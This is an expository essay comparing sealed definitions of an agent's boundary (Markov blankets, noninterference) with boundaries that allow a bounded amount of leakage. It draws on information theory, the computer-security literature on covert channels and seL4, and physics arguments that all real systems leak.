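# Defining an agent's separateness by bounded leakage instead of a sealed boundary

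## What a sealed boundary is: Markov blankets and noninterference

An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a bacterium, a person, a firm or a chess program. Calling something an agent already separates it, at least in thought, from everything else. In *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021) say that any object of study needs a boundary that separates it from its environment and lasts at least as long as the object does. Their examples are the membrane of a cell and, for a nervous system, the sensory receptors and muscles.

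The best-known exact accounts of what makes a part of the world a separate agent are based on information, because location is a poor guide. A pilot a mile away can make a remote-controlled drone's decisions, and a firm with offices in ten cities can still act as one party. On these accounts, an agent is separate when information passes between it and everything else only by permitted routes, inward through its senses and outward through its actions.

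The Markov blanket, from statistics, and noninterference, from computer security, are two precise definitions of separateness. Both require the unpermitted flow across a boundary to be exactly zero, and a boundary that meets such a standard is a *sealed boundary*. A *leakage-bounded boundary* instead keeps the unpermitted flow at or below a stated limit. Whether this is the better definition depends partly on whether any physical system meets the strict standard and partly on what the strict standard was useful for, so this section starts with the strict standard.

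Both ideas share some vocabulary. The *inside* is the agent's internal state, the *boundary* is the set of variables through which the agent senses and acts, and the *outside* is everything else. A *partition* is a choice of which variables go in each part. For a bacterium, the inside might be the chemistry of the cytoplasm, the boundary might be the receptors and flagellar motors, and the outside might be the surrounding pond. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Andrew Critch, who works on a definition of living systems for use in AI safety, calls the inside the viscera and the outside the environment. He divides the boundary into a passive part, which the environment mostly controls, and an active part, which the viscera mostly control. The parts can be any sets of variables, not just regions of space, as long as together they describe the whole state of the world without counting anything twice.

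### Bits, and what one variable reveals about another

The *entropy* of a variable measures how uncertain an observer is about it before looking. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x), it is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)),

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, since one can mostly guess the result, and a variable with four equally likely values has 2 bits.

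Learning a second variable Y usually leaves some uncertainty about X. The average of what remains is the conditional entropy H(X|Y), and the drop from one to the other is the *mutual information*:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Yasuoka and Terauchi (2011), in *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow*, calculate how much a login program leaks about a password that is equally likely to be 00, 01, 10 or 11. The program compares the password with the guess 01 and reports only whether they match. They match one time in four, and the attacker then knows the password. Otherwise three candidates remain, which is log₂ 3 or about 1.58 bits of uncertainty. On average 1.19 of the original 2 bits of uncertainty remain, so the output leaks 0.81 bits, compared with 2 bits for a program that prints the password.

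*Conditional mutual information*, written I(X;Y|Z), is how much more someone who knows Z can learn about X from Y. For example, a sensor copies the result of a fair coin flip, and a memory copies the sensor. The coin and the memory share 1 bit, but someone who has read the sensor learns nothing more about the coin from the memory, so their conditional mutual information given the sensor is 0. Conditioning can also increase mutual information. If a lamp lights when two unrelated fair coins match, the coins share 0 bits, but anyone who can see the lamp can work out one coin from the other, so they share 1 bit given the lamp. Independence therefore doesn't imply independence given the boundary, or the reverse.

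A *channel* is a table that gives the probability of each observation for each value of a hidden state. Di Pierro, Hankin and Wiklicky give an example in *Approximate Non-Interference*. Their short program holds a secret number. With probability one half it outputs the number's parity (0 for even, 1 for odd), and otherwise it outputs a random bit.

| Secret number | Output 0 | Output 1 |
|---|---|---|
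| even | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| odd | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The *prior* is the probability distribution over hidden states before anyone observes anything. It gives the probability that the number is even, which the table does not. If even and odd are equally likely, the output carries about 0.19 bits about the parity. If everybody already knew that the number was even, the output carries 0 bits under the same table, because there was nothing left to learn. This dependence on the prior affects what zero leakage means.

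### The Markov blanket

Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets as a property of networks of random variables. In Pearl's setting, a blanket is a set of variables that screens one part of the network off from another. The leap from there to membranes and sense organs came with the free energy principle, Karl Friston's theory that living things behave as if they were inferring the state of their surroundings. As Da Costa and colleagues define it, the boundary is a Markov blanket when the inside and the outside are independent once one knows the boundary:

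I(inside; outside | boundary) = 0.

Equivalently, if someone knows the state of the boundary, also learning the agent's entire internal state would not improve their guess about the state of the outside at all.

The definition leaves the inside and the outside free to be strongly related, as a small example from the same paper makes clear. It has three variables with a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, one each for outside, boundary and inside, in that order. The starting point is the precision matrix, which is the inverse of the matrix of covariances:

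```
2  1  0
1  2  1
0  1  2
```

For Gaussian variables, a Markov blanket is equivalent to zeros in the two corners of the precision matrix (the inverse of the covariance matrix), where outside meets inside. Inverting the example matrix gives a correlation of 1/3 between the outside and the inside, or about 0.085 bits of mutual information. This correlation disappears when the boundary variable is held fixed. If the corner entries are 0.01 instead of zero, the mutual information conditional on the boundary is roughly 0.00002 bits, and the boundary is no longer a Markov blanket.

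The definition of a Markov blanket does not limit how much information can pass through the boundary. A system that senses a great deal of the outside can satisfy it just as well as one that senses almost nothing. The definition does imply that the inside cannot carry more information about the outside than it carries about the boundary, because any information it has about the outside must also be present in the boundary.

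### One moment or the next

The condition above compares the inside, the boundary and the outside at a single moment, which causes two opposite problems.

Suppose an agent watched a coin land an hour ago. The coin is still on the table and the agent remembers how it fell, but is now looking at other things. The inside and the outside share 1 bit that the boundary's present state doesn't contain. By the single-moment definition, the boundary is therefore not a Markov blanket, even though the agent learned everything it knows about the coin through its eyes. This definition rules out any old memory that neither comes from a present sensation nor drives a present action, which includes most of what a person remembers. In *Causal blankets*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) credit Nathaniel Virgo with noticing the problem and regard it as serious.

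The opposite failure, in which the static blanket holds despite a leak, is worse. Suppose the outside state is set by a new fair coin toss every second, and a wire that bypasses the senses copies each toss into the inside one second later. At any moment the inside holds the previous toss, which is independent of the current one. The conditional mutual information is therefore exactly 0 and the static blanket is perfect, even though one bit per second enters through the wire.

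A dynamic version of the definition handles both cases by including the next time step. Its inward half requires that, once the agent's present inside and boundary are known, the present outside gives no further information about the agent's inside and actions at the next step. The outward half is the mirror image. With the remembered coin, the agent's next state follows from its present one, so the inward flow is 0 and the boundary holds. With the wire, the inward flow is 1 bit per step. Critch builds on the dynamic version, and in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* a perfect boundary is one where both flows are zero.

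Rosas and colleagues note that in general neither version implies the other, citing earlier criticism of the free energy principle by Martin Biehl and others. They add that the static condition is symmetric. Swapping the labels "inside" and "outside" doesn't change it, so it can't be used to tell which side is the agent.

The theory's own developers have moved the same way. Da Costa (2023), in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, writes that since the 2021 paper it has become clear that the proper boundary is a blanket over trajectories, meaning that the whole history of the inside must be independent of the whole history of the outside, given the whole history of the boundary. This definition handles both examples correctly, because the boundary's history includes the hour-old glimpse of the coin but nothing that would account for the wire. He also reports a conjecture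 that in sufficiently large and nonlinear random systems, a blanket over trajectories implies a blanket over momentary states. So far there are only partial demonstrations of this.

Rosas and colleagues try to avoid these choices by letting the dynamics determine the boundary, which they call a causal blanket. They begin with only two processes, an agent and an environment. The active variable is the coarsest summary of the agent's past that predicts the environment's next step as well as the agent's full past would, given the environment's own past. The sensory variable is the corresponding summary of the environment's past. They prove that such a pair exists, and is essentially unique, for every division of a system into two processes. Having a causal blanket therefore cannot be what makes an agent separate. They accept this, and measure how good the boundary is by the mutual information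 between the next states of the two processes, given both their pasts. The larger this quantity is, the worse the system fits the description of an agent sensing and acting.

### Noninterference

Computer scientists developed their own definition for a machine shared by several people, some of whom must not learn what the others are doing. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) proposed a test that compares the machine's output after a sequence of user commands with its output after the same sequence without group A's commands. If each member of group B would see the same output in both cases, for every possible sequence, then A does not interfere with B.

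Their first example shows how strict this is. Suppose the commands that create, write, modify or delete a certain file do not interfere with some user. If the file did not exist at the start, the machine will keep reporting to that user that it doesn't exist, no matter what anyone has since written in it.

Noninterference has a direction, unlike the static Markov blanket. If a military filing system lets reports pass from clerks up to generals but lets nothing pass down, the clerks interfere with the generals but the generals do not interfere with the clerks. Goguen and Meseguer call a group "invisible" if it can observe others without being observed.

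For a single program the test becomes very simple. Let H be a hidden input, L a public input, and O the output that an observer sees. Yasuoka and Terauchi call a program noninterfering if, for any fixed value of L, every value of H leads to the same O. Here is a two-line program that passes:

```
H := H + L
O := L
```

The first line adds the public input to the hidden one, so information flows from public to hidden, which the definition allows. The second line copies the public input to the output, so O is the same whatever H was. If the second line were O := H, the program would violate the definition.

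The login program also fails noninterference. It outputs "match" when the password is 01 and "no match" when it is 00, and one such pair is enough to fail. As Yasuoka and Terauchi observe, noninterference puts the login program in the same class as the program that prints the password outright. Careful engineering can't change this, because a login program has to reveal whether the guess was right.

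### Permitting a go-between

The Markov blanket and noninterference differ most in what they permit. A Markov blanket allows any amount of information to pass between inside and outside, as long as it goes through the boundary. Plain noninterference forbids one party from affecting what the other sees by any route. Applied in both directions between an agent's inside and outside, it gives what Goguen and Meseguer call isolation, where nothing flows in or out. An isolated system can neither sense nor act on its surroundings, so it is not an agent.

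The comparison needs a version of noninterference with permitted routes, and it took a decade to get one right. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, explains the difficulty with a device that encrypts network traffic. Plaintext messages arrive at the Red side. Their bodies go through an encryption unit, Crypto, and their headers go through a second unit, Bypass, because the network's switches have to read the headers. The Black side reassembles the messages and sends them out. The designer wants Red to affect Black only through Crypto or Bypass. But under the 1982 test, "Red must not interfere with Black" means that Red's activity can have no effect at all on what Black observes, and this device can't meet that condition because everything Black handles comes from Red. Goguen and Meseguer had suggested a way to express such policies in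 their original paper, but according to Rushby it did not work, and they recognised this in their next paper.

Haigh and Young repaired the test by changing which commands it deletes. Suppose that Red acts, then Crypto acts, then Red acts again, and then Black looks at its output. The original test deletes both of Red's actions. The revised test deletes only the later one, because no go-between acts after it and so nothing could legitimately carry its effects to Black. The earlier action stays, because Crypto may have passed something on. The machine is secure if Black sees the same thing with and without the later action. Rushby gives the general rule for chains of several go-betweens. He argues that Haigh and Young's corresponding theorem is wrong, and he had a computer check the proof of his own main theorem.

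If the agent's boundary takes the place of Crypto and Bypass, noninterference is very nearly the same condition as the dynamic blanket. Changes inside the agent may affect the outside only after some boundary variable has acted on them, and the same holds for outside changes that affect the inside. Neither condition limits what information the boundary passes on. Rushby remarks in a footnote that what the go-betweens must do is a separate problem, and a Crypto unit that forwarded every message unencrypted would pass his test. A Markov blanket can likewise let out everything the agent knows through the agent's actions.

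Noninterference still differs from a Markov blanket in requiring that no possible input, however unlikely, make a difference to the observer. A Markov blanket is a property of a probability distribution, so it depends on how often things actually happen.

### When zero leakage and noninterference coincide

Leakage can be measured as I(O; H | L), the information that the output O carries about the hidden input H for someone who knows the public input L. Yasuoka and Terauchi state that a deterministic program that always finishes is noninterfering exactly when this leakage is zero, provided the prior gives every combination of hidden and public inputs a probability above zero. They credit this result to earlier work by Clark and colleagues.

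If the program is noninterfering, the output depends on L alone, so someone who knows L learns nothing from it. If the program does interfere, at least two hidden values lead to different outputs for the same L. Both values have nonzero probability, so the output has some chance of ruling one of them out, and the average reduction in uncertainty is above zero.

Zero leakage implies noninterference only if the prior gives every possible secret a nonzero probability. Suppose the administrator of the login program has banned the password 01, and everybody knows it. The program then always answers "no match" to the guess 01, so it leaks exactly 0 bits. It still interferes, because a password of 01 *would* change the answer. Zero leakage here depends on which passwords people have, so it guarantees nothing about the program itself.

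When a program uses chance, the probabilities of its outputs can reveal a secret even if the possible outputs are always the same. In the parity program of Di Pierro and colleagues, even and odd secrets can both produce 0 or 1, but each output has probability 3/4 for one parity and 1/4 for the other. An observer who can run the program a number of times will notice the difference. The strict condition for a channel is therefore that all the rows of the table are the same, probabilities included. The theorem carries over in that form, so under a prior without gaps, the mutual information is zero exactly when the rows are identical.

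Yasuoka and Terauchi also prove the equivalence for several other measures of leakage, including one based on the chance of guessing the secret in a single try, and channel capacity, which is the largest mutual information under any prior. The choice of measure therefore doesn't matter when leakage is zero. Above zero, the measures differ. The login program, for example, leaks 0.81 bits by mutual information and exactly 1 bit by the single-try guessing measure. Replacing the strict standard with a limit on leakage therefore requires choosing a measure.

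### A detector that is right 55% of the time

A small example lets us compare the two kinds of boundary. An agent holds one internal bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent has not acted on the bit, and its boundary variables carry no information about it. A detector outside the agent reads the bit directly, bypassing the boundary, and is right 55% of the time whether the bit is 0 or 1.

| Agent's bit | Detector reads 0 | Detector reads 1 |
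|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Before the reading, an observer's uncertainty about the agent's bit is 1 bit. After the reading, it is about 0.9928 bits, the same as for a coin weighted 55 to 45. The mutual information between the bit and the reading is the difference, about 0.0072 bits. Since the boundary has nothing to do with the bit, the conditional mutual information given the boundary is also about 0.0072 bits.

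So the boundary is not a Markov blanket, either static or dynamic. Noninterference also fails, because the rows of the table differ and no boundary variable mediated the influence. The strict definitions do not distinguish a detector that is right 99% of the time, which conveys 0.92 bits, from one that is right 50.0001% of the time, which conveys about three trillionths of a bit.

The agent's own program could pass Goguen and Meseguer's test without fault, and the detector would still pick up its 0.0072 bits through the wall. Goguen and Meseguer assumed that a machine's output function covers everything the machine gives its users, and they set aside whatever people might find out in other ways. The detector doesn't read the program's output, so their test doesn't cover what it picks up.

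## Whether every physical system leaks

The detector that reads an agent's bit through the wall is imaginary, and one might think that a well-built agent need never meet one. The case against sealed definitions is that every real agent meets something like it. As a numbered argument:

1. Every physical system smaller than the universe interacts with its surroundings by some route that bypasses its senses and actions.
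2. Any such interaction carries some information between inside and outside.
3. The sealed definitions require that exactly no information gets past the boundary.
4. So no physical agent is separate by those definitions. But some agents, such as bacteria and people, plainly are separate, so the definitions have missed what separateness is.

Premise 3 follows from the definitions, but premises 1 and 2 are claims about the physical world. Each needs its own evidence, because two things can push on each other without either revealing anything about the other.

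Hearing a shout doesn't count under premise 1, because the sound comes in through the ears.

### Gravity, air and light

Gravity is the clearest example of an influence that bypasses the boundary, because it acts directly on every molecule inside a cell or a skull. Metal can screen out an electric field because positive and negative charges cancel, but mass has only one sign, so nobody can build a screen against gravity. In *Isolation and folk physics*, the philosopher Adam Elga observes that the exact paths of the molecules in a rock on a desk depend on what happens in the next room. He adds that, strictly speaking, the second law of thermodynamics never applies to anything of reasonable size, because the law is about isolated systems and gravity leaves nothing that large completely isolated.

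The influence is tiny, but it grows in a gas. The French mathematician Émile Borel made this point early in the twentieth century by imagining a small mass moved a short way on a distant star. In Elga's version, a one-pound rock on the Moon moves one foot. This changes the rock's pull on an air molecule on Earth by about 3 × 10⁻³⁷ metres per second squared, which shifts the molecule by roughly 10⁻⁵⁷ metres between collisions. Because molecules are round, a slightly different approach sends them off at a noticeably different angle, and each collision multiplies the shift by 100 or more. After about 24 collisions, which take a few billionths of a second, the shift is larger than a molecule, and molecules start hitting partners they would otherwise have missed.

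Elga describes a machine, the "Brownian amplifier", that would make this effect audible. It contains a speck of dust floating in a sealed glass container. Every ten minutes, the machine whistles if the speck last jiggled left and beeps if it last jiggled right. If someone moved the Moon rock, the machine would very soon be producing a completely different sequence of sounds.

This reasoning is classical, and quantum mechanics weakens it. If a brief disturbance leaves an otherwise isolated gas in a slightly different quantum state, later collisions spread the difference over more molecules but can't make the disturbed and undisturbed states easier to tell apart. The Moon rock still affects the gas, but the effect may stay as faint as it was at the start.

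Information also leaks through air and light, mostly outward. Every air molecule or photon that bounces off an object carries away a trace of where the object was. Physicists call the resulting loss of quantum interference decoherence, and they need very cold, very empty chambers to limit it even for small objects. Anything warm also gives off radiation that depends on its temperature, which in a brain or a computer chip depends partly on how active it is.

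Leakage has one exact limit. If nothing travels faster than light, what is happening now on the surface of the Sun makes no difference at all to what a rock on Earth does in the next ten seconds. But as Elga points out, light crosses the Earth in a twentieth of a second, so this limit does not rule out influence from anything nearby.

### Why a rock seems isolated anyway

In *On the Notion of Cause* (1913), Bertrand Russell concluded from this kind of physics that we should do without the notion of cause altogether. The fundamental laws relate the exact state of the world at one time to its state at other times, and they don't pick out a few conditions as the cause of an event. Elga calculates that predicting exactly what a rock will do in the next 0.05 seconds would require specifying the exact state of the entire Earth. Eagle (2007) replies to Russell that both of his explicit arguments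 fail if we stop tying causation so closely to determinism.

Elga accepts the physics and asks why treating objects as isolated works so well. He gives two reasons. First, distant things exert forces that are either negligible or nearly constant. The nuclear forces weaken sharply beyond the scale of an atom, few large objects near us carry much electric charge, and nearby masses don't change rapidly enough for gravity to vary much. The second reason is statistical. Tiny differences in force are very unlikely to visibly change what a rock does.

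A rock is isolated only in its approximate behaviour, and only under certain background conditions. A supernova on the other side of the Earth, for example, would destroy it within a second. Noninterference doesn't allow for background conditions, so a rock fails that test just because supernovae are possible.

Elga divides most things that are much more sensitive than rocks into two groups. Some, such as seismometers and light detectors, respond to only one kind of distant event, so we can treat them as isolated from everything else. Others, such as the Brownian amplifier, respond to nearly every piece of matter for miles around, so we can treat them as coin tosses. Elga imagines a gambler who bets on the amplifier's next sound using any rule she can follow, such as betting on a beep whenever the euro has just risen against the dollar. Whatever rule she picks, about half of the sounds she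 bets on will be beeps, because the conditions that determine the sound involve the detailed state of far too many things for her to check.

This example causes trouble for premise 2. If Elga is right that moving the Moon rock changes the sequence of sounds, then the rock interferes with the amplifier as thoroughly as anything could. But someone who hears the sounds learns practically nothing about where the rock is, since they would also need to know the position of everything else. The mutual information between the sounds and the rock is therefore close to zero. For someone who knew the exact state of the inside, though, the mutual information between the sounds and the whole outside could be as high as 1 bit per sound. How much leaks therefore depends on which part of the outside one asks about and on what the observer already knows.

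Some apparently random devices are less safe. Elga mentions casino roulette wheels in the 1970s, which most people could treat as pure chance. But the starting speeds of the wheel and the ball gave significant information about where the ball would land, and some gamblers tried to exploit it.

Philosophers of physics disagree about how to treat imperfect isolation. On the traditional view, isolated systems are fundamental, and a system under outside influence is part of a larger isolated whole. In *The Open Systems View*, Cuffaro and Hartmann (2021) instead start from systems that interact with their surroundings, and write the influence of the surroundings into the system's own equation. They argue for this partly from premise 1, since they think there are reasons from physics to believe that the cosmos is the only closed system.

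*Quantum Systems Other Than the Universe* (2024) replies that this argument loses its force because it assumes, without saying so, that Cuffaro and Hartmann's open systems are autonomous, meaning that an equation for the system alone is enough to predict how it will change. The textbook formula for a cooling cup of coffee, for example, treats the room's temperature as a fixed number and ignores what the air is doing, so it becomes inaccurate when someone opens a window. Exact autonomy is therefore about as hard to find as exact isolation. Premise 1 still stands, but describing an agent as an open system does not give it a sealed boundary, since the description only assumes that the outside affects the agent in a fixed way.

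### Lampson's confinement problem

According to physics, influences get through a system's boundary. Whether anyone could send a message with them is a separate question, which computer security researchers took up in the 1970s.

Suppose a customer runs an outside firm's tax program on his private accounts. The program needs to see the accounts, but the customer wants to be sure that it can't pass them on to the firm. Lampson (1973) named this the confinement problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. He points out that a leak is worse than a wrong answer in one respect, because a wrong answer gives the customer evidence for a complaint, while he will generally never find out about a leak.

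Lampson lists the ways out that he could think of and sorts them into three kinds.

*Storage channels* use anything the program can write and its owner can later read, such as a file or, less obviously, the lock that stops two programs from opening the same file at once. A program that is only allowed to read a file can still open and close it, and its owner can tell whether the file is open by trying to open it too. Lampson shows that three such files are enough to send a stream of bits.

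The service needs *legitimate channels* to work. His example is the bill, because the service's owner must get a copy. Suitably restricting the bill's format can cut the leak to a few bits or a few tens of bits, but eliminating it takes much more drastic measures.

*Covert channels* were never meant to carry any information. If the tax program alternates between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, other programs on the same machine run slightly faster or slower, and the owner can use one of them to detect the change. The signal is noisy, but Lampson notes that a suitable code will transmit the message reliably however small the effects are, "provided they are not zero".

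That remark is the best engineering support for premise 2. The detector that is right 55% of the time conveys 0.0072 bits per reading, so a sender who could set the agent's bit anew before each reading could in principle send about one reliable bit per 140 readings. This argument assumes a sender who controls the effect and can repeat it. Nobody controls the speck of dust in Elga's amplifier, so the argument does not cover every physical influence.

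Lampson thought that confinement was possible. His simplest rule forbids the confined program from calling any other program, but he calls it "quite impractical" because it would rule out even a request to read from the disk, which can leak information. His better rule is masking, in which the customer fixes in advance everything the program feeds into its legitimate and covert channels. For example, the customer would set the bill before the work starts, as with a purchase order. The operating system would then hold the program to the agreed pattern of use, if necessary by slowing it down or adding unneeded disk accesses. Someone would have to list every channel first, and Lampson doubted that there was any rigorous way to do this for a system of even moderate complexity. Enforcement could also take a lot of resources. In the same paper, which gave covert channels their name, he therefore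 mentions a less demanding option for customers who can accept some leakage, which is to bound the capacity of the covert channels.

Steven Lipner replied two years later. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he concluded that designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing the covert ones seemed likely to slow the system unreasonably. To stop leaks through timing, each program would need a clock that depended only on its own activity. Lipner was unsure this was possible, because the machine's users have a sense of time independent of it.

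### The seL4 kernel

If any real system refutes the argument, it should be seL4, a small operating system kernel. A kernel is the innermost program of an operating system, which controls the hardware and decides what every other program may do. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) proved mathematically that information in this kernel flows only where the configuration allows, a version of noninterference with permitted routes, of the kind Rushby worked out. Their proof applies to the 8,830 lines of C code that make up the kernel, whereas earlier proofs of this sort applied to simplified, handwritten models.

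They assume that all programs that run after startup are malicious, work together, and were written with knowledge of the entire system's code. These programs may run any instructions in any order, but they still can't get any information about what is in a compartment that the policy closes to them, as long as the assumptions hold.

The work took about 51 person-months and turned up channels that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. One arose because the kernel deletes an object only when the last reference to it disappears, so a program that gives up its own reference can find out whether another compartment still holds one. The fix was to keep a spare copy of every such reference where no program can reach it, so that no program ever gives up the last one. Another channel came from the signals that devices send to interrupt the kernel. The fix was to switch off all of these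 except the timer's and have programs check their devices regularly instead.

The proof does not cover fine-grained timing. In the 2013 version, a program could delay the start of the next program's turn by making a request to the kernel just before its own turn ended. Shared caches were another known leak. Murray and colleagues acknowledge both, and they argue that the absence of such channels is "not fully enforceable" on modern commodity hardware, so the best anyone can expect is to reduce how much information they carry. *What the Proofs Assume*, the seL4 project's own summary of its assumptions, states that the confidentiality proof assumes the hardware model includes every relevant channel. The developers write that they know this assumption is false and that proofs about information flow "can never be absolute".

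A cache is a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data. It can leak information between programs that share it, even if their regions of main memory are entirely separate. When one program uses its own data, it pushes some of the other program's data out of the cache, and the other program then runs slightly slower. The first program can therefore send a signal by choosing which of its own data to use, without accessing the second program's memory.

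Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, treated the separation of programs in space as a solved problem and set out to separate them in time as well. For each shared piece of hardware, the kernel either gives each program its own part or wipes the hardware between turns and then waits until a fixed moment to start the next program. The wait matters because the time it takes to wipe a cache can depend on what was in it.

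This works only if the hardware supports it. Sison (2026) reports in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that the x86 and Arm machines in Ge's tests had no instruction for wiping many of the small memories inside the processor core, and sometimes no way to turn them off, so some timing channels could not be closed. Gürkaynak, Benini, Heiser and colleagues (2020), in *Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core*, tested the defences against five known channels on an open-source processor and confirmed that without hardware support the defences had high overhead and were incomplete. Wistoff and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*, added this support as a single new instruction, fence.t, which clears the vulnerable state of the core and makes the time needed to switch programs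 independent of what ran before.

*Where are we with Time Protection* (Sison, 2026) reports the latest measurements, from tests by Varun Sethu in 2025. They concern a case much like an agent's boundary, in which one program may send data to another and nothing may come back. If the two share a block of memory, the receiver leaks information back just by reading it, because its reads change what is in the cache and the sender can time the difference.

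| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain shared memory | The sender's timings track how much the receiver read |
| Copying the data between separate memories at each switch | No correlation found, at a cost of about 19–34% per page of data |
| Clearing the shared part of the cache by loading other data over it | Still leaks when the shared memory is large enough, because the cache partly chooses at random what to discard |

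The first result in the table shows a leak, and the second shows that Sethu closed it as far as the test could detect. The test estimates the mutual information from a limited number of timings and compares it with what chance alone would produce, so "no correlation found" doesn't rule out a sufficiently small leak.

A proof would be better, but it is unfinished. Sison reported in September 2026 that the team's first approach had broken existing proofs in more than 685 places, not counting those already repaired, and that the team had switched to another approach. The team was still working on the proof for the abstract model of the kernel, and the proof for the C code was to follow. A research processor called Cheshire now has the instructions that earlier machines lacked. For ordinary machines, the group behind this work, Trustworthy Systems, still says on its *Time Protection* project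 page that complete protection is not possible on present hardware.

So seL4 complicates the argument without refuting premise 1. Its proof shows that leakage is exactly zero in a mathematical description of a machine. Each time someone has added detail to that description, such as caches or clocks, more leaks have appeared, and engineers have then closed many of them. Even a complete proof about timing would not cover heat. In 2015, researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel made two neighbouring computers with no network connection exchange signals through the heat they gave off, at 1 to 8 bits an hour. At the top rate, a 256-bit encryption key would take 32 hours to send.

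### When an interaction carries nothing

Premise 2, that any interaction carries some information, is false if taken literally. A perfectly uniform hollow sphere exerts no net gravity on anything inside it, because the pulls from different parts of the shell cancel. If the sphere swells or shrinks evenly, no information about the change reaches the inside, even though every part of the shell keeps pulling on everything there.

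Randomness, like symmetry, can keep an agent's state hidden even when that state affects the outside. Suppose an agent's bit is combined with a fair coin toss before it escapes, so that the outside receives the bit itself on heads and its opposite on tails. For either result of the toss, flipping the agent's bit flips what the outside receives. But the outside is equally likely to receive 0 or 1 whatever the agent's bit is, so the received bit alone carries no information about it. The one-time pad, a secure form of encryption that uses each random key only once, works this way, and Elga's amplifier is a messier version of the same process.

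Both exceptions are fragile. One speck of dust on the sphere spoils the symmetry. A coin with a 50.1% chance of heads leaks a little information, and if the coin leaves any trace that an outsider can find, the outsider can recover the whole bit.

Digital circuits bring leakage close to zero more robustly. A logic gate treats any voltage close enough to the level for 0 as a 0 and outputs a clean 0, so small disturbances disappear at every step instead of building up as they do in a gas. Suppose the noise in the gate's input follows a bell curve, and the gate makes an error only when the noise is more than ten times its typical size in one direction. It then makes about one error in 10²³ steps. If a bit outside the circuit shifts the input voltage by a hundredth of the typical noise, the error rate changes by about a tenth, and the gate's output carries roughly 10⁻²⁶ bits of information about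 the outside bit per step. At a billion steps per second, that adds up to less than a billionth of a bit in a year.

This is above zero only because a bell curve never quite reaches zero. If the noise had a hard upper limit below the gate's threshold, the disturbance would never change an output and nothing would leak. Thermal noise has no such limit in the standard theory, and rarer events can also exceed the threshold. The seL4 developers give the example of a cosmic ray that changes a value in memory, which their proof does not protect against.

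Premise 2 therefore needs to be weaker. Interactions carry some information unless they cancel exactly or are completely blocked. An agent made of warm matter interacts with its surroundings in many ways, and a sealed boundary would require every one of these interactions to cancel or be blocked at once. So it is overwhelmingly likely, though not certain, that no physical agent has a sealed boundary if "inside" means its complete physical state. The conclusion is much less secure if "inside" means only the zeros and ones in a computer's memory, or only the rough behaviour Elga has in mind.

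## Whether exact boundaries survive as idealisations

If every agent is open to influences that bypass its senses and actions, anyone who keeps the exact definitions has to say what they describe. They might describe Markov blankets that form by themselves in large systems, as some physicists claim. They might describe regions with boundaries thick enough for the finite speed of light to seal them. Or an exact boundary might be an idealisation, like the frictionless plane in mechanics, which people accept even though real planes are rough.

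### The sparse coupling conjecture

In a large system, most things do not affect each other directly. A tree affects a neuron in someone's visual cortex only through light, the eye and the optic nerve. A system with many missing direct links is *sparsely coupled*. Friston, Heins and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Chaos and Markov Blankets*, conjecture that in a sufficiently large and nonlinear system, missing links are enough to produce blankets. If one variable does not directly influence another, the two should be independent once all the other variables are known.

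The argument applies to a system in a steady state, where the variables keep changing but their probabilities do not. The direct influence of one variable on another is then a sum of several terms, one of which contains the pair's entry in a matrix (the precision matrix, if the variables are Gaussian). If that entry is zero in every state of the system, the two variables are independent given the rest.

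A missing link makes the whole sum zero, so either every term is zero, which gives the blanket, or nonzero terms cancel. Terms that cancel everywhere must have exactly the same mathematical form, and Friston and colleagues think this becomes vanishingly rare as the number of variables grows. They accept that terms usually cancel in linear systems, where each variable affects the others in proportion to its own value.

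The argument's weak point is its assumption that cancellation would be a coincidence. If two variables have no link, the terms must add up to zero in any steady state the system reaches, so the rarity of chance cancellation among unrelated terms is a poor guide to how often these terms cancel.

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues analysed linear systems in which each variable drifts back towards its average while its neighbours and random noise push it around, and the inside and outside have no direct link. The steady state is Gaussian, and a blanket requires zeros in the precision matrix entries that pair an inside variable with an outside one. They expanded these entries in powers of the coupling strength. The first-order term is always zero, so weakly coupled systems have approximate blankets. The second-order term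 is generally not zero, because every boundary variable that influences both the inside and the outside contributes to it.

A small example makes the reason visible. Suppose the position of an agent's hand, b, pushes both an internal variable, x, and an object outside, y:

```
rate of change of b = −b + noise
rate of change of x = −x + c·b + noise
rate of change of y = −y + c·b + noise
```

The three noises are independent and equally strong, and c is the strength of the pushes. Both x and y take time to respond, so each still depends on where the hand was a moment ago, which the hand's present position does not fully determine. In the steady state, x and y therefore have a correlation of c²/(4 + c²) even when b is held fixed.

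| Strength of the pushes, c | Mutual information between inside and outside, given the boundary |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0000045 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.0025 bits |
| 1 | 0.029 bits |
| 2 | 0.21 bits |

Halving a weak coupling cuts the leak by a factor of about 16, but no value of c above zero gives a blanket.

Aguilera and colleagues found some exceptions. The second-order term vanishes if influence runs in a single circle, from the outside to the senses, then to the inside, the actions and back to the outside, although stronger coupling generally breaks this blanket too. Perfectly symmetric couplings, in which each variable affects its neighbour exactly as strongly as the neighbour affects it, give an exact blanket at any strength. Living things rarely have such symmetric couplings; a page, for example, affects a reader's eye without being affected by it.

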